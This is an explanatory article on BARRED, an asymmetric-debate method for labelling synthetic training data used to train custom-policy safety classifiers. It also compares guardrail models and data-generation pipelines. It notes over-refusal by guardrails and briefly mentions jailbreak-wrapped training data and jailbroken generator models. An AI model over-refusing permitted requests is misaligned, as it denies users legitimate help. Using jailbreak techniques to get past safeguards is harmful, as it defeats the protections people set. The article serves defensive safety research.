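# Asymmetric debate as a way to label synthetic training data for safety classifiers

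## Why safety classifiers need labelled examples, and why debate is used to make them

Asymmetric debate is a method for checking the labels on training data written by a language model. One model argues that an example deserves a particular label and never changes its position. Other models read the example and the argument and judge whether the label is right. They may revise their verdicts, and the example enters the training set only if they all agree with the label. The accepted examples are used to train a safety classifier, or guardrail, which checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system against a policy.

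Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes two kinds of guard: input guards, which check the user's message before the main model receives it, and output guards, which check the reply before the user sees it. Either kind can miss a violation or block something harmless, an error called over-refusal, and a guard that makes fewer errors of one type tends to make more of the other. The check also adds delay and cost to every request it screens.

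Many of the rules a company wants enforced have little to do with harm in general. For example, *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests its method on the rule "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees". Coordinates are harmless in most conversations. Under this rule, a repair company's chatbot may give a customer the coordinates of the nearest service centre, but not those of a named technician. A rule that an organisation writes for its own system is a custom policy. Breaking one can be expensive, even when it concerns something like refunds, which no standard list of AI harms includes. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake.

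### Three ways to enforce one rule

The easiest option is a ready-made classifier whose harm categories its developers fixed during training. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are examples, and they detect things like violence, hate and self-harm. Hoover and colleagues tested several of them on DynaBench, a set of 543 dialogues paired with custom policies. They measured F1, which combines the share of violations caught (recall) with the share of alarms that were justified (precision); 100 is perfect. WildGuard averaged 80.0 on six conventional safety benchmarks but scored 20.9 on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 72.1 to 13.1, even though the researchers had added a "Policy Violations" category to its instructions. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found the same with Qwen3Guard, another fixed-category model, which caught about 2% of the violations in DynaBench. The few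 alarms it raised were mostly correct, but a guardrail that misses so many violations would do almost nothing to enforce the GPS rule.

A second type of guardrail takes the policy as text, together with the conversation, each time it runs. The University of Maryland and the bank Capital One trained one such guardrail, DynaGuard, on dialogues covering some 40,000 policies, and its 8-billion-parameter version scored 73.1 on DynaBench. Another, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reasons from the policy to a verdict and shows the reasoning to the developer. The big advantage of these guardrails is that the policy is easy to change. If the repair company decides to allow coordinates of service centres, somebody adds a sentence to the policy and the guardrail follows it from the next request.

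Reasoning takes time. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) timed a range of guardrails on the same four graphics processors. The paper's own model, AdaGuard, is also from Capital One and is unrelated to the AdaGuard by Feng and colleagues. It has about 4 billion parameters and three modes: it can answer immediately, reason about every policy, or decide for each policy whether reasoning is worth the extra tokens. The last column below gives F1 on policies that were not in AdaGuard's training data.

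| Guardrail | Where the rule comes from | Average seconds per check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | fixed categories | 0.83 | 73.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | fixed categories | 1.44 | 77.5 |
| DynaGuard (8B), no reasoning | policy text | 2.34 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard (8B), reasoning | policy text | 6.73 | 79.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), low effort | policy text | 8.12 | 86.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B), high effort | policy text | 62.97 | 77.7 |
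| AdaGuard, no reasoning | policy text | 2.64 | 86.6 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning where needed | policy text | 7.45 | 88.2 |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | policy text | 11.55 | 88.2 |

At high reasoning effort, gpt-oss-safeguard took a minute per check and its score fell nine points, so more reasoning does not guarantee better verdicts. The fixed-category models do much better here than on DynaBench, probably because Kazemi Rad and colleagues built their policies by rewriting the categories of public safety datasets. Much of what those policies forbid is therefore what Llama Guard and WildGuard already check for. The GPS rule has more in common with DynaBench.

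OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and costly to run on everything. Internally, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only some content on to the reasoning model. The model is also less accurate when it has to apply several policies at once. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version got every label right for 46.3% of inputs in this setting. This is a harsh way to score, since a single wrong label counts as a failure, and the much bigger general model GPT-5-thinking managed only 43.2%.

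The remaining option is to train a small classifier for the GPS rule only. A model with one narrow task can be far smaller, and therefore faster and cheaper, than one that must understand any policy. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) compared a trained 1-billion-parameter model with a prompted GPT-5.2 on two applications inside JPMorgan Chase. The small model reached an F1 (here averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) of 92 against 73 at spotting attempts to hijack the system's instructions, and 66 against 45 at spotting off-topic questions. The tests were small, with 114 and 46 unsafe queries, and another model wrote the GPT-5.2 prompts, so a careful engineer might have narrowed the gap. Still, the results are consistent with OpenAI's concession.

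A single-rule classifier takes more effort to prepare than to run. Someone has to assemble its training data, then reassemble the data and retrain the classifier whenever the rule changes.

### Why the labels are missing, and what happens when a model supplies them

OpenAI explains that a traditional classifier infers the policy from labelled examples, by finding what the unsafe ones have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. It is never given the policy itself. For the GPS rule, the training set therefore has to contain coordinates of both technicians and buildings, and requests that the chatbot refused as well as ones it granted, each with the correct label. If every example with numbers in it is a violation, the classifier may learn to block any text that contains numbers.

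Few organisations own such a collection. OpenAI describes curating thousands of examples by hand. Lakara and colleagues say that violations are the scarce part, because a company's logs are full of harmless queries and annotation at the scale training requires is often infeasible. A company that has never leaked an employee's location, for example, has no real leaks to use as training data. Even DynaBench, a benchmark made for custom policies, has few examples per rule. Mazza and Levi found that only two of the 278 rules in its test set had at least 20 annotated dialogues, including at least one violation. The GPS rule was one of them, with 22 dialogues.

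This is why synthetic data, meaning examples that a model writes, is appealing. A large model, the teacher, produces labelled examples, and a smaller one, the student, trains on them. The student then does the daily classification, so the organisation pays for the teacher only once.

Anthropic showed in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) that written rules can be enough to start producing labelled examples. To block questions about chemical weapons, the team wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permitted explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse then wrote queries across those categories, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removed accidental refusals. The team expanded the remaining data by translating it,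 paraphrasing it and wrapping it in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), and added harmless material. With the resulting classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of training, compared with 14% without them. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computing power needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. Few companies that need a classifier for their own rule, such as one about GPS coordinates, have Anthropic's resources or a model without refusal training.

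Without them, two problems become serious. The first is that the generated examples are too similar. Asked for a thousand violations of the GPS rule, a language model tends to repeat the same scene, in which a customer asks where the technician is and a chatbot gives a latitude and longitude. A student trained on those examples will not recognise a leak that looks different. Lakara and colleagues address this by having one model write examples and a second model try to tell them from real queries. The second model's reasons are then added to the first model's instructions. Compared with data generated in a single pass, this raised the student's F1 from 86 to 92 on hijacking attempts and from 45 to 66 on off-topic questions. But the second model is designed to judge only whether an example looks real, not whether it breaks the rule.

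The other problem is wrong labels. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), which describes software for generating data from written policies, warns that a model asked for "unsafe" examples follows the sense of "unsafe" it learned in training, even when the policy defines it differently. The model also tends to produce harmless examples, and a student trained on these as violations learns to over-refuse. For the GPS rule, for example, a safety-trained teacher told to write a leak might write a chatbot that declines to give the location, and the dialogue would go into the training set marked as a violation.

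Researchers call wrong labels in training data label noise, which does more harm when the errors follow a pattern. If a teacher mislabels occasional dialogues at random, the correct labels on similar dialogues usually outweigh the mistakes. If it regularly marks the coordinates of service centres as violations, the student learns that error as part of the rule, and more data labelled the same way only reinforces it.

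Hoover and colleagues give some idea of how much label noise to expect. They had GPT-4o label their training dialogues one rule at a time, because models are more accurate on single rules than on long lists. People then checked 743 of the labels and agreed with 92.6%. The sample leaned towards long policies and long conversations, so agreement across the whole dataset may well be higher. But the team had already thrown out ambiguous rules and reworked its pipeline four times to get past 90%. Cases close to the line between compliance and violation are the most needed for training a classifier, and anyone who deliberately asks for them should expect lower agreement.

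### Two traditions called debate

A model can check each label for errors, but a single checker may repeat the teacher's mistake. Debate is meant to help by raising reasons that a single checker would have missed. AI researchers use the word "debate" in two senses, which come from different problems.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how a person could oversee an AI system whose answers are too hard to check. They proposed a zero-sum game in which two systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. In their example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand,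 because each debater has a strong incentive to bring up whatever hurts the other's case.

The method depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think should be tested in each setting. Their theoretical argument for it is an analogy with computational complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle problems in the class NP when shown a single proposed answer with its evidence. The same judge watching two perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is believed to be much larger and includes perfect play in many board games. They also ran one small experiment, in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

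In the newer tradition, models debate without a judge or a winner. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of debate to get better answers from existing models. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, they nearly always converge on the same answer. Three copies debating for two rounds got 82% of arithmetic problems right, compared with 67% for a single model. Du and colleagues noticed that the models tended to agree readily, and that instructions which made them less willing to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

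BARRED, short for Boundary Alignment Refinement through Reflection and Debate, is the fullest published attempt to use debate for labelling training data. Arnon Mazza and Elad Levi of the company Plurai released it in April 2026 and presented it the same year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to the lay summary on the conference site, it gives organisations accurate guardrails without annotation teams. The method starts from a description of the rule and a few unlabelled examples. It chooses a target label, has a model write a boundary case meant to fit that label, and gives the case to an advocate and two judges. Unless both judges end up agreeing with the target label, the method sends the case back for rewriting, and it discards the case after repeated failures. The student model is trained on a thousand surviving examples. In Mazza and Levi's tests, the best student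 model did at least as well as every prompted model they compared it with.

Mazza and Levi cite Du and colleagues for their debate mechanism. As in that tradition, the judges read one another's reasons and may change their verdicts. But the division into a party that argues and parties that decide looks more like the 2018 debate game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In that game, a debater wins by exposing the opponent's bad arguments, which protects the judge from them. BARRED has no second debater, so a judge who suspects that the advocate is wrong has to find the flaw alone or read about it in the other judge's objection.

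"Asymmetric" refers to this difference in roles, in which the advocate must keep its position while the judges can change theirs. It doesn't refer to a difference in ability, since Mazza and Levi used the same model, GPT-5-mini, to write the examples and to judge them. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid asymmetry between debaters and match them closely, because a debater that is too strong can lie in ways the other cannot refute. The advocate's stubbornness also differs from the kind that helped in the experiments of Du and colleagues, where each model defended an answer it had worked out itself. BARRED's advocate defends a label that the program drew at random before the example existed.

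## How the candidate examples are written

BARRED receives a rule and a few unlabelled examples, called seeds, that show what the texts should look like. The seeds don't have to be real. For the GPS rule, Mazza and Levi generated ten customer service transcripts on arbitrary topics, and for a rule about health advice they took 20 texts from an existing benchmark. A model uses the rule and the seeds to list situations in which the rule could matter. A program then draws from this list each time it needs a new example.

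### Listing the situations

The list has two levels. A dimension is a way examples of a policy can vary, and an instantiation is one concrete value of that dimension. For instance, one dimension of the GPS rule could be what the coordinates refer to, and its instantiations could be a service centre, a company van and a technician's phone.

The model proposes dimensions after reading the rule and some of the seeds. Mazza and Levi instruct it to name only dimensions that can affect the verdict, which excludes details such as the brand of the customer's washing machine. They also suggest some that it might overlook, such as where in a conversation the decisive evidence appears and how a user might try to jailbreak the chatbot. BARRED removes dimensions that are close in meaning to others, and the model then lists "all reasonable instantiations" of each remaining one. It marks every instantiation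 as relevant to violations, to compliant examples or to both, and gives it a probability between 0 and 1.

The request for probabilities comes from verbalized sampling, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) to reduce mode collapse, the sameness of generated text. They attribute mode collapse partly to the people whose ratings train chatbots. In 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The more typical answer is the one that a base model gives a higher probability. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained as a chatbot.

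According to their derivation, training on such ratings raises the base model's probability for each equally good answer to the power γ = 1 + α/β, then rescales the results to add up to 1. α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Any γ above 1 makes common answers more common. Suppose the customer asks for a technician's location in 60% of a base model's dialogues and a van's location in 40%. A γ of 5 changes that split to 88% and 12%.

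A request for a single example will therefore usually produce the technician. The most typical reply to a request for several examples with their probabilities, however, is a varied list. Zhang and colleagues tested this on synthetic data. They had two models write sets of 1,000 competition mathematics problems in response to different kinds of request, then trained three small models on the results. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems requested in lists and to 36.1% when the lists included probabilities.

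Most of the improvement over single requests thus came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) casts further doubt on the value of asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage within 100 answers when asked plainly for all of them, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% compared with 92.4%. BARRED's request for "all reasonable instantiations" is close to the plain request, so the probabilities may add little.

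### Drawing a combination

For each new example, the program picks a dimension, an instantiation of that dimension and a target label, each uniformly at random. The published algorithm doesn't use the model's probabilities or its marks for which labels suit an instantiation. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for leaving out the probabilities. They compared weighted and equal chances when simulating conversations, and equal chances worked well when the model itself decided how many options to list, as it does in BARRED.

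The model could also make the draw, but language models are bad at choosing randomly, even when they can state the correct odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives an example in which a model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs, far from the target distribution. A model asked to vary its own scenarios and labels could easily overuse one option in the same way.

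Although every option in a draw is equally likely, an instantiation gets more examples if the model happened to describe its dimension in less detail, with fewer instantiations. With ten dimensions, an instantiation that is one of five in its dimension appears with a given label in 1/10 × 1/5 × 1/2 of draws, or ten in a thousand. If its dimension had 20 instantiations, it would appear with that label in two or three draws in a thousand.

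The table follows three instantiations of the GPS rule through the draw. Mazza and Levi published only the instantiation about general locations, and the rest of the table is illustrative.

| Instantiation | Suits | Text needed for "violation" | Text needed for "compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinates belong to general locations or landmarks, with no link to staff | compliant | None is possible | The chatbot gives the coordinates of a service centre |
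| The coordinates belong to a company van | both | The chatbot locates the van that a named technician is driving | The chatbot locates a van parked at the depot with no driver |
| The customer claims to be a technician's manager | both | The chatbot believes the claim and gives the technician's coordinates | The chatbot declines and offers to pass on a message |

BARRED draws the violation label half the time, however rare violations are in the company's own traffic. The finished dataset can still be unbalanced, because when BARRED discards an example after failed rewrites, it draws a new label along with everything else. The label that is harder to write examples for therefore ends up with fewer of them.

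### Writing to a label

The generator receives the rule, a seed, the instantiation and the target label. It has to write a boundary case that deserves the target label and imitates the seed's subject area and style. A boundary case is one close to the line between compliance and violation. The generator also gives reasons for the label, which the advocate uses later. The student doesn't train on these reasons, although Mazza and Levi suggest that it could.

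Choosing the answer before the text helps when a model can write a text to fit an answer but can't work out the answer from the text. Josifoski, Šakota and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation*. GPT-3.5 could not list every fact in a text under the exact names that a database uses, because it didn't know those names. But when the team gave it a set of facts from the database, it could write a text that expressed them. The team made 1.8 million pairs of facts and texts this way. On a test set made the same way, small models trained on those pairs beat the previous best model of their size by 57 points of F1.

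Writing a violation of the GPS rule is also easier than classifying a finished conversation under it. A classifier must find any coordinates, work out whom or what they belong to, and decide whether giving them counts as disclosure. A model writing a violation only needs to have the chatbot read out a named technician's position, because it can choose a case with an obvious label instead of having to judge whatever conversation it is given.

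BARRED loses part of this advantage because it requires boundary cases. The generator cannot choose an obvious case, and the closer its example is to the boundary, the more it has to make the same fine judgement as a classifier. The label "compliant" also leaves almost everything about the text open, and the instantiation fills in only some of it, whereas a list of five facts determines most of what a text must contain.

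This drawback is worth accepting because obvious cases teach a classifier little about where the line is. For BARRED, Mazza and Levi took the idea from *Intent-based Prompt Calibration* (2024), which Levi wrote as lead author with Brosh and Friedmann. That earlier system improves a prompt instead of training a classifier. In each round, a model writes difficult examples, a person or another model labels them, and a model revises the prompt to address the mistakes. The team tested the system on detecting spoilers in film reviews, treating labels from GPT-4 Turbo with a much more detailed prompt as correct. With 50 training examples, the full system reached 88.4% accuracy on GPT-4 Turbo and 72.6% on GPT-3.5, compared with 83.3% and 62.6% without synthetic data.

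The 2024 system labelled its examples after writing them, so it could still use a draft that landed on the unexpected side of the line, whereas in BARRED such a draft is an error. The 2024 system also showed its generator which examples the current prompt had got wrong, so the generator could target those weaknesses. BARRED's generator has no classifier to test its drafts on. It is only instructed to write something that would challenge a good classifier, so it has to guess what is difficult. Levi and colleagues found that removing the repeated rounds of generation lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by about one point and GPT-3.5's by between five and six, though GPT-3.5's results also varied by about four points between runs. If weaker models do benefit more from such feedback, BARRED's small students might benefit too.

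### How a draft misses its label

In one published draft for the GPS rule, the generator wrote a clear violation even though the target label was "compliant". The instantiation was consistent with that label because it called for coordinates with no link to staff. In the draft, a customer with a noisy washing machine asks where the nearest technicians are, and the chatbot replies with the names and coordinates of three of them. The instruction to make the case difficult may have led the generator to include technicians, but the result isn't a boundary case for either label. Both judges rejected the draft.

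A draft can also satisfy the instantiation but not the label, because the instantiation directs the generator's attention to one part of a rule while the label depends on the whole rule. Another of Mazza and Levi's rules requires an AI agent's plan to end with a closing tag and use only the tools on a given list. The program drew the label "valid" and an instantiation in which the closing tag also appears earlier in the plan. The generator got the tags right but used a Wikipedia interface that wasn't on the list, so the plan was invalid.

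Josifoski and colleagues had people compare 50 texts with the facts they were supposed to express. Even with the better of two GPT-3.5 models, 22% of the intended facts were missing from the texts, and 15% of the facts in the texts were not intended. The problem persists with newer models, although they write better. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) describe labels in generated data as often unfaithful to the text. They generated 10,000 course reviews, drawing labels such as "negative about workload" separately from the course, the student and the writing style. A second model scored how well each review supported its labels. Training on only the better-supported reviews reduced errors in judging sentiment on one set of real student feedback.

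BARRED draws the instantiation and the label independently, so the generator can be given an impossible task, such as writing a violation in which the coordinates have no link to any employee. If 40% of instantiations suit only one label, then 20% of draws pair an instantiation with a label it doesn't suit. The generator must then depart from one or the other. Departing from the instantiation does less harm, because the example can still match its label and only the variety of the data suffers. The judges wouldn't notice, since they see the rule and the text but not the instantiation. If the generator departs from the label, the example is mislabeled and the judges have to catch it. Using the marks that the model has already supplied would avoid many of these pairings without extra work.

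### How much the list covers

Mazza and Levi tested whether a longer list of instantiations leads to a better classifier. They generated training data from random selections of different sizes and ran each size five times. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of instantiations, so going from 10 to 20 would help about as much as going from 50 to 100. They conclude that a moderate number of well-chosen instantiations captures most of a task.

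They also tried to measure coverage directly. A language model rated the relevance of every instantiation to every test example from 0 to 1, and an example counted as covered if at least one instantiation scored above 0.5. Coverage increased with the number of instantiations as well, but some increase was almost certain, because adding an instantiation to a list can only raise the number of covered examples or leave it unchanged.

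Errors by the rating model add to the effect. If it wrongly scored 2% of irrelevant pairs above 0.5, and these errors were independent, a list of 50 irrelevant instantiations would appear to cover 64% of the test examples. Checking a sample of the ratings by hand would show how much of the measured coverage is real.

Accuracy is the better evidence here because people wrote or checked the labels on the test examples. It supports using more instantiations, but it doesn't show whether dimensions are the best way to find them. The experiment compares longer lists with shorter ones, not with other methods such as a single request for a thousand different situations.

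### Other ways to generate examples

All the variety in BARRED's examples comes from what one model can generate, and no step compares the examples with real traffic. Fence, a JPMorgan Chase method by Lakara and colleagues, relies on that comparison. It starts with several hundred harmless queries from an application's logs. A generator writes new violations or alters real queries to test the limits of the rule. A second model, the discriminator, tries to tell the synthetic queries from the real ones. A third model then revises the generator's prompt to encourage whatever fooled the discriminator and remove whatever gave the synthetic text away.

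The real texts are all harmless and the synthetic ones are all meant to be violations, so an obvious violation is a good clue that a text is synthetic. When the team tried to improve the discriminator's prompt as well, the discriminator drifted into separating safe text from harmful text instead of real from synthetic, so they kept its prompt fixed after that. Pressure on the generator to make its texts look real may also push it to violate the rule less clearly.

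The same split affects the student. Fence's training set for off-topic questions has 250 real harmless queries and 250 synthetic violations. A student could do well on it by learning to recognise synthetic text, so realism is essential for Fence. BARRED's generator writes the examples for both labels, so a synthetic style doesn't indicate the label, even if it makes the whole dataset less like real conversations.

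*SingGuard-NSFA* (SingGuard Team, 2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, gets its variety by using many generators. The guardrail protects AI agents from threats such as data theft and hijacked instructions. To train it, 74 open-source models received definitions of 185 kinds of risk and wrote pairs of texts, one risky and one harmless but similarly worded. For the GPS rule, a pair might be two copies of a dialogue that differ only in whether the coordinates belong to a technician or a service centre. Both contain the same kind of numbers, so the student has to learn what the numbers refer to. BARRED generates each example separately, so it would produce such a pair only by chance.

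To preserve these pairs, the SingGuard team removed near-duplicates within the risky texts and within the harmless ones, but not across the two groups, which would have deleted the most closely matched pairs. Another model then labelled every text, and the team discarded those whose label differed from the intended one. After translation into other languages and a final check by a larger model, about 935,000 examples of user queries remained. A company with one rule doesn't need a dataset this large, but it could ask a single generator for pairs.

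*SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a related guardrail for which a jailbroken model wrote the harmful texts and a normally trained model wrote the harmless ones. This avoids refusals, but a student could learn to tell the two writers apart. Another of the team's techniques avoids this shortcut by editing the rule and leaving the text unchanged. For example, if the GPS rule gained an exception for emergencies, a dialogue that gives an ambulance crew a technician's position would change from a violation to a compliant example.

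*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* warns that even a generator that doesn't refuse may use a definition of "unsafe" that differs from the policy's. IBM's team found that open-source models struggled to write malicious examples for some kinds of risk. In those cases, an earlier version of IBM's software, which didn't use the written policy, produced safe examples without any warning. The newer version checks each generated request against the policy and keeps only the unsafe ones, which makes such failures easier to notice. The team also put more seed examples into the prompt for the risks that the models struggled with.

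Mazza and Levi's published draft contains a leak where the GPS rule called for compliance. Given safety training, one would expect the opposite error, a refusal where the rule calls for a leak. Replacing the generator with a jailbroken model would not have prevented the leak, and a filter that checked only the intended violations would have missed it.

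## How the advocate and judges test a label, and what happens to rejected examples

The debate between the advocate and the two judges is meant to catch drafts like the one that leaked the technicians' coordinates. Mazza and Levi limit it to two rounds and use GPT-5-mini at medium reasoning effort for all the generative roles. The advocate receives the example, the target label and the generator's reasons for that label.

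The two judges have different personas. One is told to favour recall, so it should answer that a criterion holds even in doubtful cases. The other is told to be strict and favour precision, with no "interpretive leeway", so it should give that answer only in clear cases.

How the criterion is worded determines which judge is tougher on violations. For the GPS rule, the judges decide whether the chatbot disclosed an employee's location, so the lenient judge is quicker to find a violation. For the rule about plans, they decide whether the plan is valid, so the lenient judge is quicker to accept a bad plan. A company could accidentally swap the two roles by rephrasing its rule from "the reply discloses a location" to "the reply protects locations".

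### What each judge reads

According to the prompts that Mazza and Levi published, a judge in the first round receives its persona, the criterion and the example, and returns its reasons, a confidence level and a verdict of true or false. The prompt has no slot for the target label or the advocate's argument. The paper's main text, however, describes the judges as evaluating the example together with the advocate's arguments. If the printed prompt is complete, the first round consists of two blind verdicts, and the arguing begins in the second round.

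Blind verdicts are the better design. A judge who doesn't know which label the program drew can't lean towards it.

The prompt for the second round contains the other agents' responses and a notice that at least one of them disagreed with the judge's verdict. It also includes instructions to check whether their arguments are "both correct and relevant" and not to change the verdict automatically. The other agents include the advocate, and in a published debate one judge refers to the "Advocate agent" by name. But the prompt omits the fact that the advocate has a fixed position, so a judge could easily mistake its support for an independent opinion. Mazza and Levi do not print the advocate's prompt.

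BARRED then applies this acceptance rule:

Valid(x, y, r) = 1 if Σᵢ χᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = k for some round t ≤ T, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the example, y is the target label and r is the generator's reasoning. There are k judges and at most T rounds. The term χᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ is 1 if judge i gives the target label after round t, and 0 if it gives the other label. With two judges and two rounds, BARRED keeps the example if the sum reaches 2 after either round.

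The advocate has no vote under this rule, and two hesitant verdicts count as much as two certain ones. The phrase "for some round" means that the debate ends once both judges agree on the target label. If the label is wrong and both judges accept it in the first round, they never reconsider it, whereas if both reject it, the advocate can try to persuade them in a second round. The debate can therefore add examples to the set that passed the blind vote, but it can't remove any.

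*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a filter for guardrail data that does use confidence. Several models judge each example separately, without a debate. The filter drops an example if the models reach no majority. It also drops an example labelled unsafe if a majority judges it safe, but drops one labelled safe only if a confident majority judges it unsafe. It doesn't rewrite any examples. With only two judges, BARRED's unanimity rule is no stricter than a majority rule, because one vote out of two is not a majority. With a third judge it would be stricter, because one dissenter could still block an example.

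### A judge changes its verdict

Mazza and Levi use an example from their health advice task to show how a debate can change direction. A user asks what a vaccine adjuvant is and how it works in flu vaccines. The chatbot explains that an adjuvant is an ingredient that strengthens the immune response and names several that manufacturers use. The target label is "no health advice".

In the first round, the advocate argues that the reply is purely informational, with no recommendations, prescribing or dosing guidance. One judge accepts the label for much the same reasons. The other writes that the reply contains health advice "under a lenient judgment of borderline cases", so it is presumably the judge instructed to favour recall. The sum is 1, and the debate continues.

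The advocate then repeats its argument word for word. The judge who had accepted the label keeps its verdict and accuses the lenient judge of treating any health-related information as advice. The lenient judge switches to accepting the label, explaining that both other agents found the reply informational and that advice usually means guidance someone can act on. The sum is now 2, so BARRED keeps the example.

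The final label looks right, but it's hard to tell what changed the lenient judge's verdict. The judges disagreed only about the meaning of "advice", not about the content of the reply. The best argument against the lenient reading, that it would turn all health information into advice, came in the same round as the switch, so the lenient judge had not yet read it. It had read two statements that advice involves recommendations. It may have found that definition convincing, or it may have switched because it was outnumbered.

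Both are plausible, judging by *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Wu and colleagues had teams of models debate logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Each model first proposed a solution, then discussed the characters one by one and could revise its answer. The puzzles have known solutions, so the researchers could check whether the revisions were improvements. Sound reasoning was the best predictor of improvement, but pressure from a majority made models less likely to correct errors independently.

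In BARRED, that pressure always favours the target label. Whenever the judges split, the advocate sides with the judge who accepts the label, so the dissenter faces two opponents. This speeds up agreement when the label is right, but when it is wrong, it puts pressure on the judge who noticed the error to give in, even though the advocate has to defend the label either way. The second-round prompt could reduce this problem by telling the judges that the advocate's position is assigned. They could then weigh its argument without counting it as a vote.

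The advocate's repetition also shows how much BARRED differs from the debate game of Irving, Christiano and Amodei, in which debaters answer each other's objections. BARRED's advocate received an objection about borderline cases and didn't respond to it. It contributed one argument to this debate, which a judge had already come up with unaided.

### Patterns in 1,350 debates

A debate with two judges and two rounds can unfold in seven ways. The table lists them by how many judges accept the target label after each round.

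| Accept in round 1 | Accept in round 2 | Result | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no second round | kept | immediate agreement |
| 1 | 2 | kept | persuasion towards the label |
| 1 | 1 | rejected | lasting disagreement |
| 1 | 0 | rejected | persuasion away from the label |
| 0 | 2 | kept | complete reversal |
| 0 | 1 | rejected | broken consensus |
| 0 | 0 | rejected | lasting agreement against the label |

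Mazza and Levi recorded 1,350 debates while generating data for the rule about plans. In over 30% of them, the judges did not accept the target label at once. Among these debates, Mazza and Levi highlight cases of persuasion, lasting disagreement and broken consensus.

Persuasion means that the judges split in the first round and agree in the second. They can end up agreeing with the advocate, as in the vaccine debate, or against it, as with the plan involving the unlisted Wikipedia interface, which one judge accepted at first and both rejected in the end. Lasting disagreement means that the judges split in both rounds, even if each has changed sides.

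In a broken consensus, the judges agree in the first round and split in the second. Since agreement on the target label would have ended the debate, both judges must have rejected that label at first, and one then switched to it. This switch is the clearest sign that the advocate's argument can change a verdict. BARRED still rejects the example because the debate is limited to two rounds, so the only practical effect is that the generator receives one objection instead of two. A third round would give the converted judge a chance to persuade the other, whether or not the label is correct.

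In the remaining debates, just under 70%, both judges accepted the label immediately. If the printed prompts are complete, they did so before reading anything from the advocate, so most debates on this rule were simply votes. The share could be quite different for another rule. A model can check a plan's closing tag and tools against the text, but whether a reply counts as health advice depends much more on interpretation, so judges would probably split more often. Mazza and Levi give these statistics only for plans. They also count changes of verdict without checking how many were correct, so the 30% measures how often the judges did not both accept the label immediately, not the accuracy of their final verdicts.

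### How BARRED rewrites a rejected example

In their lay summary, Mazza and Levi describe the panel as "discarding or fixing cases where they disagree". Fixing, which the paper calls refinement, always changes the text and keeps the target label, even if both judges are sure that the other label is correct.

BARRED gives the generator the failed text, the objections of every judge who rejected the label, and the same instantiation and target label as before. The prompt states that the debaters could not agree on the label and calls for a new version that fits both the label and the instantiation. It also repeats the instruction to write a challenging boundary case. The new version then goes through its own debate. The judges' first-round prompt doesn't include the earlier version or objections, so in that round the judges can't approve a text merely because it addresses those objections.

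This continues until the judges accept a version or BARRED drops the example after a maximum number of rewrites, R_max. Mazza and Levi do not report the value of R_max.

The refinement prompt contains only the latest failed version and the objections to it, so a third attempt could bring back a fault that the second had removed. Both the first prompt and the refinement prompt also require the generator to state which label fits its own text, but the published algorithm doesn't use the answer. If the answer differs from the target label, BARRED could request a rewrite immediately, without running a debate.

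#### The repeated question

One of Mazza and Levi's rules requires a chatbot to send a fixed redirect message once a user has repeated or rephrased the same message three times. For one example, the program drew the label for a user who has not reached that limit. The instantiation called for messages that replace a word with its opposite, and specified that these should not count as repeats.

The generator wrote a conversation about parlays, which are bets that combine several wagers called legs. The user asks whether adding legs increases the payout, then whether adding legs decreases it, and finally whether removing legs decreases it. This is a boundary case because the wording changes each time and the second question reverses the first, but a person could answer all three with the same sentence.

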